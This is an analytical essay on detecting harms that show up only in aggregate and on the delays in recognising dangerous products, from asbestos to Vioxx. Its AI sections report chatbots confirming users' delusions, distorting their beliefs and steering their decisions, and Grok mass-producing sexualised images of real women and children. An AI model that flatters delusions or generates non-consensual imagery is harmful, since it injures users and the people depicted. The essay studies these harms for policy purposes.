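A well-known case of harm that its victims could not see comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that a large teaching hospital used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically put forward those in the top 3 percent.

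The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's cost as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the software rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. When the researchers retrained the software to predict a mixture of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

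A patient the hospital left out had nothing to report and probably didn't know the score existed. Each doctor saw only a small part of the pattern. Even a routine accuracy check would have found little wrong, because the software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the disparity because they could compare the scores and diagnoses of nearly 50,000 people.

Journalists Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner needed a similarly large dataset for their 2021 audit of mortgage lending for The Markup. They used records that US lenders must disclose by law, and found large racial disparities in 2019 loan approvals even after controlling for applicants' finances. The public records include everyone who applied but leave out credit scores, which might explain part of the gap.

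### Finding a pattern in individual reports

Obermeyer's team and the mortgage journalists started from complete records. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, asked whether a regulator could find the same kind of pattern from complaints. Their method requires data on who uses a system, but not on how each person fared, and checks whether any group's share of the complaints is larger than its share of the users.

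Suppose women make up 40 percent of a lender's applicants and 60 percent of the people who complain about it. Their share of complaints is 1.5 times their share of applicants. That could mean that the lender treats women worse, or that women complain more readily. If β is the ratio that the test has established (1.5 here), and b is the most by which the group's complaints per harmful event could exceed the average, then

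relative risk ≥ β / b

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If women file at most 25 percent more complaints per harmful event than the average applicant, the lender harms them at least 1.2 times as often as average. If they might file 50 percent more, the complaints don't show that it treats them worse at all. Complaint data cannot reveal b, so somebody has to estimate it another way or assume it.

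The test has to run while complaints are still arriving, which creates a risk of false alarms. An official who checks the figures every morning will eventually find a group that looks overrepresented by chance. One of the two tests that Dai and colleagues describe avoids this by working like a bet. For each group, the regulator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the next complaint will come from that group. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a group that makes up 10 percent of applicants files more than 15 percent of complaints. With one possible bet size, each complaint from the group multiplies the money by 1.425, and each complaint from anyone else multiplies it by 0.925. On average, the regulator breaks even if the group files exactly 15 percent of complaints and loses money if it files fewer.

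So a large win is evidence that the group is overrepresented. The regulator raises an alarm for a group when the $1 bet on it has grown to the number of groups divided by the false-alarm rate the regulator will accept. With 29 groups and a 10 percent rate, that is $290. A bet with no expected profit has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. Across 29 groups, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10 percent, even if the regulator checks the results after every complaint. That limit applies to a single system, so a regulator watching 100 lenders could still expect up to ten false alarms.

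Dai and colleagues also prove that the test will eventually catch any overrepresented group, but this can take a long time when the excess is small. In the invented example, the group's dollar should reach $290 after about 110 complaints if the group files 30 percent of them, and after about 670 if it files 20 percent. The real test is somewhat faster because it adjusts the size of the bet as it goes. When two groups are overrepresented by the same ratio, the test takes longer to catch the smaller one.

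Dai and colleagues replayed real US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and later studies confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. Dai and colleagues had some benefit of hindsight, because they already knew which side effect to look for.

Nobody collects complaints of this kind about mortgages, so Dai and colleagues simulated them using the 2019 lending data. They looked for groups that lenders often refused despite healthy levels of debt. In one version, every rejected applicant complained. Such complete reporting doesn't help an official who reads complaints one at a time, but the test needed only about 520 complaints, on average, to flag a group. The first groups it flagged had suffered refusals that looked unjustified about 1.65 times as often as average.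 When the researchers raised the ratio they tested for from 1.2 to 1.8, the test needed nearly 10,000 complaints.

The method wouldn't have helped the hospital's patients, who didn't know that a computer had passed them over. It works when people know that something bad happened to them but can't tell whether it was part of a pattern. Someone also has to combine the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems don't do this deliberately, and that such systems seem to have achieved little beyond the individual cases.

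### Psychological effects of chatbots

Chatbot users may not think anything bad has happened to them. The best figures come from the companies, which can read or scan conversations that nobody else sees. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and the same share seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. Some people fall into more than one group, so the figures can't be added together.

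OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, and that finding rare conversations means tolerating some false positives. In a hypothetical case where 0.05 percent of users show signs of psychosis, a detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags only 0.03 percent of everyone else will flag about 0.07 percent of users. More than 40 percent of the users it flags will show no signs of psychosis.

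Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. People have psychotic episodes and suicidal thoughts without chatbots, and some of them now type about it. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, someone would have to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without it, the quantity B in the formula for population-wide causation. OpenAI's figures contain no estimate of B. Several explanations fit them equally well:

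- ChatGPT makes some users worse.
- People who are already unwell use ChatGPT more than other people do.
- ChatGPT helps some of the people it flags, for example by directing them to a crisis line.

The weekly share also does not show how many cases are new, since a person with a long illness could be counted every week.

OpenAI has better evidence about its own model. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards in these areas by 65 to 80 percent. That estimate measures what the model wrote and doesn't show whether users fared better. The standard is also debatable, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

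Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). An AI model rated whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to hand over important personal decisions, scoring each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was distortion of beliefs, such as Claude confirming a user's delusion that the government was after him. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day.

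The ratings are rough. More than 95 percent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale a rating can be that close and still confuse moderate with severe. The ratings also measure only the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values on Claude's advice in 0.018 percent. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because they could see only one conversation at a time and most people don't return to tell a chatbot what happened.

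Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings show why a complaints system would miss much of this. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs up than average, and so did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users who regretted sending a message that Claude had written gave lower ratings. A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore hear from the person who regretted a break-up text but probably not from the person who now believed that his neighbours were spies.

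Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. It roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, and people may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Incident records based on news reports are little help in detecting a slow trend like this because they are skewed towards dramatic events, though Mengesha and colleagues have tried to use them to study chatbots and self-harm.

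A company could learn much more about whether a new model causes harm by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing how the two halves fare over several months. Outsiders can't run that experiment, and it gets harder once everyone has the new model, as happened with Horizon.

### Mass production of small injuries

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of the opposite problem, in which every injury is a separate event and there are too many to handle one by one. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok's public account there to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly.

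Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before. They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, judged about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised, counting people in swimwear. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample. Scaling up gave about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of children. By the square-root rule, chance alone gives that last estimate a range of about 18,000 to 28,000.

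The most quoted figure, 6,700 images an hour, comes from the researcher Genevieve Oh. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) describes it as an average over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, for images that were "sexually suggestive or nudifying". Gomez and colleagues give it as the peak rate of non-consensual images, but Oh did not establish who had consented. It was also probably not the peak, since the Times estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour over the whole nine days. A more telling comparison is with the other leading sites for such images, which averaged 79 an hour on the same day.

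Victims could report images, but reporting did little good. Maddie, a 23-year-old student, found that strangers had used Grok to show her in a bikini and then in dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X and heard nothing back, according to The Star. When she reported another post by one of the same users, X replied that it broke no rules. Complaints like hers went to the company that ran the chatbot and would not have appeared in any regulator's statistics.

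The number of harms recorded depends on what a body counts as one incident. The OECD's AI incident monitor puts about 3 million images into a single entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). If regulation were triggered by 100 incidents a year, the whole episode would have counted as 1% of the threshold. Gomez and colleagues suggest grouping incidents that share a root cause and judging their combined severity, and their procedure did escalate the Grok case once they had grouped it. But they concede that the case didn't reach the second-highest level in any single category of harm on their scale, because distress and loss of dignity don't match the scale's descriptions.

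The new harm still became front-page news within days. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January, and about a week later said it would stop Grok's account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a case on 12 January, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). This quick attention is good evidence for the view that governments can wait. But researchers could count the images only because Grok posted them in public. Conger and colleagues noted that X's new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

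Official responses took much longer than detection. Ofcom's case was still open in October. The EU's ban on systems that make such images took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), about eleven months after the flood of images began. EU law already required X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She doubts that Europe needed a new rule as much as it needed to enforce the existing one.

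### Harms too small to regulate

A sceptic could object that harms visible only in totals often go unnoticed because they hardly matter to anyone. A $3 overcharge does no one serious harm. If a chatbot makes millions of people slightly less patient with their friends, the total harm may look large while no individual life is much worse. The products also do good, and a lonely person may be better off talking to ChatGPT at three in the morning than to nobody.

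This objection is strong against harms that really are small, but it doesn't apply to harms that are merely hard to prove. The hospital's patients missed out on help with several chronic diseases at once. That is a serious loss, but they couldn't see it because they had nobody to compare themselves with. Suppose a chatbot with 800 million users caused a psychotic episode in one user in a million each year. Eight hundred people a year would become seriously ill, and probably none of their families could show that the chatbot was the cause.

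Where the loss to each person is small, a government should weigh the total loss against the benefits, and it will often conclude that a ban is a bad idea. If software saves each of 100 million people $10 a year and costs each of them $3, withdrawing it would leave them $700 million worse off. Making the company return the $3 might still be worthwhile. But the published data on chatbots include neither number, and until someone measures both, any claim about whether the benefits outweigh the harm is a guess.

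Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. The people who asked Grok for pictures presumably enjoyed them, while the women in the pictures were harmed and got no benefit. In a chatbot conversation, the same person may be both helped and harmed, so weighing the benefit against the harm is easier to defend.

Regulators can also choose in advance how large an effect has to be before they act. With Dai and colleagues' test, a regulator who doesn't care about small disparities can set a higher β, but then has to wait for more complaints. Gomez and colleagues propose something similar for standing conditions, borrowed from finance, where firms compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be an abnormal change in a harm's rate, severity or distribution, so a small, steady harm would never set it off. Companies would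 first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but don't match.

A trigger based on change would have fired almost at once for Grok, whose image output rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. It would be much less useful for a harm that already existed when measurement began. The hospital's software could have underrated Black patients by the same amount every year from the day it was installed, and a regulator watching for change would have taken that as normal.

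## How long earlier harms took to be recognised

Governments have waited for observed harm many times, usually without calling it a policy. The table gives rough dates for six products that turned out to be dangerous.

| Product | Use began | First credible warning | Decisive evidence | First effective action | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1879 | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1955–64 for cancers | UK rules in 1931, barely enforced until 1969; ban in 1999 | 250,000–400,000 deaths expected in western Europe over 35 years |
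| Cigarettes | 1880s, when machines began rolling them | 1939 | 1950–54 | UK ban on television advertising, 1965 | About 100 million deaths in the 20th century |
| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1922 | 1979–83 | US phase-down, 1973–86 | About 824 million IQ points in the US |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1985–87 | US aerosol ban, 1978; Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Mostly averted |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | 1961 | 1961 | Withdrawal, 1961 | More than 10,000 babies |
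| Rofecoxib (Vioxx) | 1999 | 2000 | 2004 | Withdrawal, 2004 | 88,000–140,000 serious heart cases in the US |

Historians could dispute several of these entries, because a warning looks more credible once it has come true. The best-known collection of such cases is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013.

Some delays occurred because nobody able to act knew what was harming people. Others came after scientists had established the cause, while companies disputed the findings or governments hesitated. Better measurement would have shortened the first kind of delay much more than the second.

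### Asbestos and latency

Companies began mining asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A year later the London doctor Montague Murray examined a 33-year-old who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said ten people had worked in his room when he started, and he was the only one still alive. Gee and Greenberg point out in *Asbestos* that nobody checked his story.

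In 1906 the physician Montague Murray told a British government inquiry that lung disease from asbestos was now less likely because employers took more care over dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of industrial diseases. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

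The first proper study of asbestos workers came in 1930, when the British factory inspectors Merewether and Price examined 363 of them. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, and in nobody who had worked with it for less than four. They examined only people still at work, so they missed anyone who had become too ill to continue. In 1931 Parliament introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules. But the rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years.

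The cancers took longer to recognise because of their long latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the injury. Lung cancer from asbestos usually appears 20 to 25 years after first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. By 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll could show that long-serving workers at one factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, but the company's directors tried to stop him publishing.

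Mesothelioma was easier to link to asbestos than lung cancer was, because almost nobody gets it without exposure to asbestos. In 1955 a South African doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases near the asbestos mines. He and a pathologist, Wagner, interviewed the families and colleagues of the dead and found earlier exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some had been exposed only by playing on waste dumps as children. Wagner published in 1960, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Lung cancer was already common among smokers, and the British government took until the 1980s to compensate asbestos workers who had it.

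The latency of asbestos diseases also gave the industry a recurring excuse. Factories gradually reduced their dust, so by the time researchers had measured the danger of the old conditions, companies could say that the new ones were safe. Nobody could prove otherwise for another 20 to 40 years, and by then conditions had changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna" and trace it from Murray's remark in 1906 to claims made in the 1960s. They also describe workers who pointed to the healthy old men at the factory's annual pensioners' party as proof that asbestos was harmless, overlooking the men it had killed.

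In the delay formula, latency adds directly to L, the time that reports take to arrive. It also means that some people already exposed will be harmed later, even if use stops. If use of a product doubles every ten years and its injuries take 40 years to appear, the product's use in the year that deaths reach a threshold will eventually cause 16 times as many. *Mineral Dusts are Dangerous* (Slavin, 2006) cites an estimate of 90,000 mesothelioma deaths in Britain between 1968 and 2050, 65,000 of them after 2001. Britain's asbestos ban took effect in 1999, so more than 70 percent of the estimated deaths come after it.

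The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, soon after experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs. The study was done for Greenpeace, which had an interest in a large number. The last 28 years of delay were not caused by difficulty detecting the harm, because the evidence was already public. The European Environment Agency notes that governments ignored even "loud and late" warnings. An explicit harm trigger might have helped, since it would have obliged a government to act on deaths it already knew about.

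### Cigarettes and manufactured doubt

Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Many doctors thought X-rays had simply made the disease easier to diagnose, and others suspected car fumes or the tar on new roads. In 1939 a German doctor, Franz Müller, compared the smoking habits of lung cancer patients and healthy men, but few people abroad read his paper.

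In 1950 Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a larger comparison. Two of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 similar men with other illnesses. The gap looks small because 96 percent of the comparison group smoked too. If every man in London had smoked, the researchers could have compared only heavy smokers with light ones. They also made that comparison and found that heavy smokers were at greater risk. They then wrote to British doctors about their smoking and followed some 40,000 of them. By 1954 enough of the doctors had died to confirm the result.

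The detection lag ended around then, but the tobacco companies prolonged the argument. In January 1954 they published a statement in more than 400 American newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The US Congress required a mild health warning on packets in 1965 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971, but neither rule limited the cigarette itself.

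Casper and colleagues see the same tactics in later disputes over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and think AI companies could use them too. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence", and set his words beside a 2024 letter by Lofgren and others about SB 1047. The passages sound alike, but the doctor was speaking 15 years after Doll and Hill's paper, whereas Lofgren was writing about disasters that had not happened. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that she was wrong.

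The tobacco case is better evidence of a practical problem with waiting for observed harm before regulating. Someone has to declare that the product caused the harm, and companies that expect a rule to follow will contest that declaration for as long as they can.

### Leaded petrol and the missing baseline

Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Petrol containing the compound went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. By then a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned that lead dust would settle along busy roads. In October 1924 five workers died and dozens fell ill at a New Jersey plant that made the compound.

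At a government conference in 1925, Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the manufacturers, proposed a harm trigger, saying that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it was an actual danger to the public. An expert committee then examined 252 garage workers, drivers and others over several months and found no grounds for a ban. It warned that years of slight exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease, and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government left the research to industry, and Kehoe's laboratory did most of it for about 40 years.

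Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested, including farmers in rural Mexico, and concluded that the body naturally contains it. The geochemist Clair Patterson came to doubt this while measuring the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, and he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory to get rid of it. In 1965 he argued that typical Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. Kehoe had looked for unexposed people and found none, much as the Post Office lost its comparison group once every branch had Horizon.

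The first big drop in leaded petrol use came mainly because cars built from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them. Health had little to do with it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had also ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol in 1973 to protect health. Ethyl, which sold the lead compound, sued, arguing that the EPA had to prove actual harm first. In 1976 a federal appeals court disagreed, holding that the law let the agency act on a significant risk.

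Stronger evidence came after the phase-down began. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that Massachusetts schoolchildren with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, although none had symptoms of lead poisoning. A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by about 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. Ethyl had wanted such proof beforehand, but the phase-down itself produced it. The EPA cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol by about 90 percent from 1986, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

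The sociologist Michael McFarland and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans then alive by about 824 million points in total. The average loss was between two and three points per person, too small for any parent or teacher to notice or for a complaints system to find. Researchers had to compare each child's measured exposure with a test score to detect it.

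### The ozone layer and the unread data

Midgley also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators from about 1930 and later in spray cans. CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable, so they seemed a great improvement on earlier coolants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light.

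The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. The University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* dates the ban to 1978, while the European Environment Agency gives 1977, when federal agencies proposed it. In 1979 the European Community adopted only a voluntary limit on production. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) calls the response to Molina and Rowland immediate. It was quick compared with the response to asbestos, but it left most other uses of CFCs unrestricted.

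Evidence of the harm came in May 1985, when Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their Halley station fell sharply each spring. NASA satellites had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, the truth is more complicated than the popular story that NASA's software threw away the low readings as errors.

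The software did flag any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of how much ozone lies overhead, because until 1983 nobody had recorded one below 200. In August 1984 NASA's team began processing the data for October 1983 and noticed that far more readings than usual were flagged. They suspected the sensor and compared its figures with those from the South Pole, the only Antarctic station whose current data they could get, which showed about 300 units. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument, but they did not report the mistake until 1986. A Japanese station had recorded low ozone in 1982, but few people noticed when its results appeared in December 1984. By then NASA's team trusted its own data enough to offer a paper to a conference planned for the following August, but Farman's group published first.

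In an interview quoted on RealClimate, Farman complained that agencies spent millions launching an instrument but refused "to pay one person's salary just simply to look at what comes back". His own group had been lucky. Britain had measured ozone at Halley since the 1950s, originally to help with weather forecasting, and managers considered ending the work in the early 1980s because nothing seemed to be changing. At the time, a backlog of handwritten readings covering the years when ozone began to fall had not yet been entered into a computer.

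Governments moved quickly once the public had seen pictures of the ozone hole. They adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFC production, on 16 September 1987, while some scientists still thought that air currents or the solar cycle might explain the ozone loss. Aircraft measurements that same season confirmed that CFCs were the cause. The United Nations estimates that action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract (Collaborative on Health and the Environment, 2013). Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

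The Antarctic ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2066, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The WMO ranked the 2025 hole among the five weakest since 1992. It has also warned that the network of ground stations tracking the recovery is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Monitoring is hardest to fund when it finds nothing alarming, but readings from such years let Farman's group recognise a decline.

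### Thalidomide and Vioxx

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide without prescription as a sedative in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug damages the embryo if the mother takes it during a few weeks of early pregnancy. Many of the affected babies had hands or feet growing almost directly from the body, a condition so rare that a doctor could go a whole career without seeing a case.

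By 1961 children's clinics in West Germany were repeatedly seeing babies with severe limb malformations. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers what they had taken during pregnancy, and in mid-November he telephoned Grünenthal to say he suspected its drug thalidomide. The company withdrew it within two weeks. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died soon after birth.

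West Germany took four years to recognise the conspicuous birth defects caused by thalidomide, partly because it had no national register and each clinic saw only its own cases. The manufacturer, Grünenthal, had also spent two years playing down reports that the drug damaged adults' nerves. In the United States, the drug needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer reviewing it, read about the nerve damage in a medical journal and kept asking for better evidence of safety. The drug never went on general sale there, and the country had 17 known cases of birth defects, mostly from samples that doctors had given out. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide harmed embryos, but she was able to stop it because the law let her demand evidence of safety before anyone had observed that harm.

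Rofecoxib injured far more people than thalidomide, but no doctor could have spotted the harm as Lenz did. Merck launched the painkiller in May 1999 under the name Vioxx, mainly for arthritis. Many of its users were elderly, and heart attacks are common at that age. In a later trial, patients on Vioxx suffered heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year, compared with 0.78 on a placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen about one extra case every three years, among others that would have happened anyway.

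The first strong sign that Vioxx could cause heart attacks came from a trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000. Merck ran the trial to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. It was gentler, but the Vioxx group had about five times as many heart attacks. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. In 2005 the journal's editors disclosed that the published article had left out three heart attacks in the Vioxx group. Merck said these had happened after the trial's cut-off date for counting.

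Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after the placebo trial confirmed the danger. That trial was testing whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues then used the records of 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

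Thalidomide was on sale for four years and Vioxx for a little over five, so the rarity of an injury affected the time to recognition less than one might expect. It had a large effect on how people found the harm. Doctors recognised thalidomide's injuries without statistics because such injuries were otherwise rare, but only trials and very large sets of records could separate the extra heart attacks caused by Vioxx from ordinary ones. Merck might have sold Vioxx for decades if it had never run a large trial for some other purpose.

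### A vaccine that regulators caught in time

RotaShield is a good case for waiting. It was a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials before its approval, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside another part and blocks it, compared with 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance. The FDA approved the vaccine in August 1998, and officials watched for intussusception.

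By early July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases to the government's system for vaccine side effects, most of them within a week of a dose. With 1.5 million doses given, about that many cases would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so on 16 July the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised them to stop giving the vaccine while it investigated. Its staff traced infants with the condition in 19 states and compared their vaccination records with those of healthy infants. They found a sharp rise in risk in the two weeks after the first dose, or roughly one extra case for every 5,000 to 10,000 infants vaccinated. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October, 14 months after its approval.

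Refusing approval early would have prevented perhaps a hundred injuries, but it would also have kept a useful vaccine out of use if the trial result had been a fluke. Waiting worked because the CDC knew which injury to look for, the injury followed the vaccine within days, and clinics had recorded who received which dose and when. The CDC could also act within days of becoming suspicious, without a new law.

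The outcome still had a drawback. Rotavirus killed few American children but several hundred thousand a year in poorer countries, where the vaccine's benefits would have far outweighed one extra bowel blockage per 10,000 vaccinated children. Those countries had no other rotavirus vaccine until the mid-2000s.

### How the cases were chosen

RotaShield rarely appears in books about ignored warnings, because the warning wasn't ignored. The editors of the first volume of *Late lessons* chose its 14 case studies from well-known hazards whose effects were already clear. They acknowledge that every case was a "false negative", meaning a real danger that governments had treated as harmless, and say that most contributors had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the one on asbestos, had helped to set up the first register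 of asbestos mesotheliomas.

These choices make early warnings look more reliable than they are. Deane named asbestos as one of four dusty trades that inspectors had looked at in 1898, and few people remember the other three. Suppose that inspectors and doctors gave warnings about 100 products and 20 of the warnings were right. A history of those 20 would make every ignored warning look like a blunder, although a government that restricted all 100 products would have been wrong 80 times. It might still have been right to restrict them. If a needless restriction does one unit of damage and ignoring a true warning does ten, ignoring all 100 warnings does 200 units of damage and restricting all 100 products does 80. But nobody can make that calculation from the 20 true warnings alone.

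The agency did look for false alarms. For the first volume it asked industry representatives for examples and received none that it thought would stand up. For the second, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had called overregulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists later had at least 67 percent confidence that the risk did not exist. Four passed:

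- the US government's decision in 1971 to have farmers plant extra maize, in case a crop disease returned
- the vaccination of 40 million Americans in 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- the US warning label on the sweetener saccharin from 1977
- the FDA's reluctance to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs

In about a third of the 88 cases the risk was real, and in another third scientists had not settled the question. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", which is more than their count can support, partly because their definition only covers cases where a government restricted the product. It excludes the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which led frightened parents in Britain to stop having their children vaccinated. The undecided third may also contain many false alarms. For example, it included brain tumours from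 mobile phones, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Restricting a product can itself keep a case undecided, as prof serious argues about early rules for AI.

However, the 88 cases came mostly from books by opponents of regulation, who had an incentive to choose their best examples. A third of those turned out to be real dangers, which weakens their argument. The review can't give the rate of false alarms among all warnings. Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* uses a better design, starting with 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, about products from DDT to contraceptive pills, and checking 30 to 50 years later which had proved true. Mazur looked for features that people could have seen at the time, such as who first raised the alarm and what biases they had. Some features helped to separate the true warnings from the false ones, though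 not with certainty.

The same selection effect makes detection lags look shorter than they are, because historians can date the recognition of a harm only if somebody recognised it. If a product slightly raises the risk of a common disease and nobody has ever compared it with an alternative, it has no entry in the table and may never have one. The histories therefore exaggerate how often ignored warnings were true and leave out the harms with the longest lags.

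### What carries over to AI

AI spreads much faster than any of these products did. Cigarettes took decades to become a mass habit, whereas ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of people in less than three years. The agency warned in 2013, in a statement on PreventionWeb, that rapid adoption could spread risks faster than society can recognise them. Fast adoption does make it easier to detect striking but very rare injuries, which would take years to show up in a small market but would soon produce many cases among hundreds of millions of users. It helps much less with injuries like those from Vioxx, because the number of users who would have had the same injury anyway grows as well.

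Most AI harms also appear sooner after exposure than those of asbestos. A person tricked by a cloned voice into wiring money loses it the same day. A few possible harms are slower, such as the effect on children of learning to write with a chatbot, and the asbestos record is a fair warning about those.

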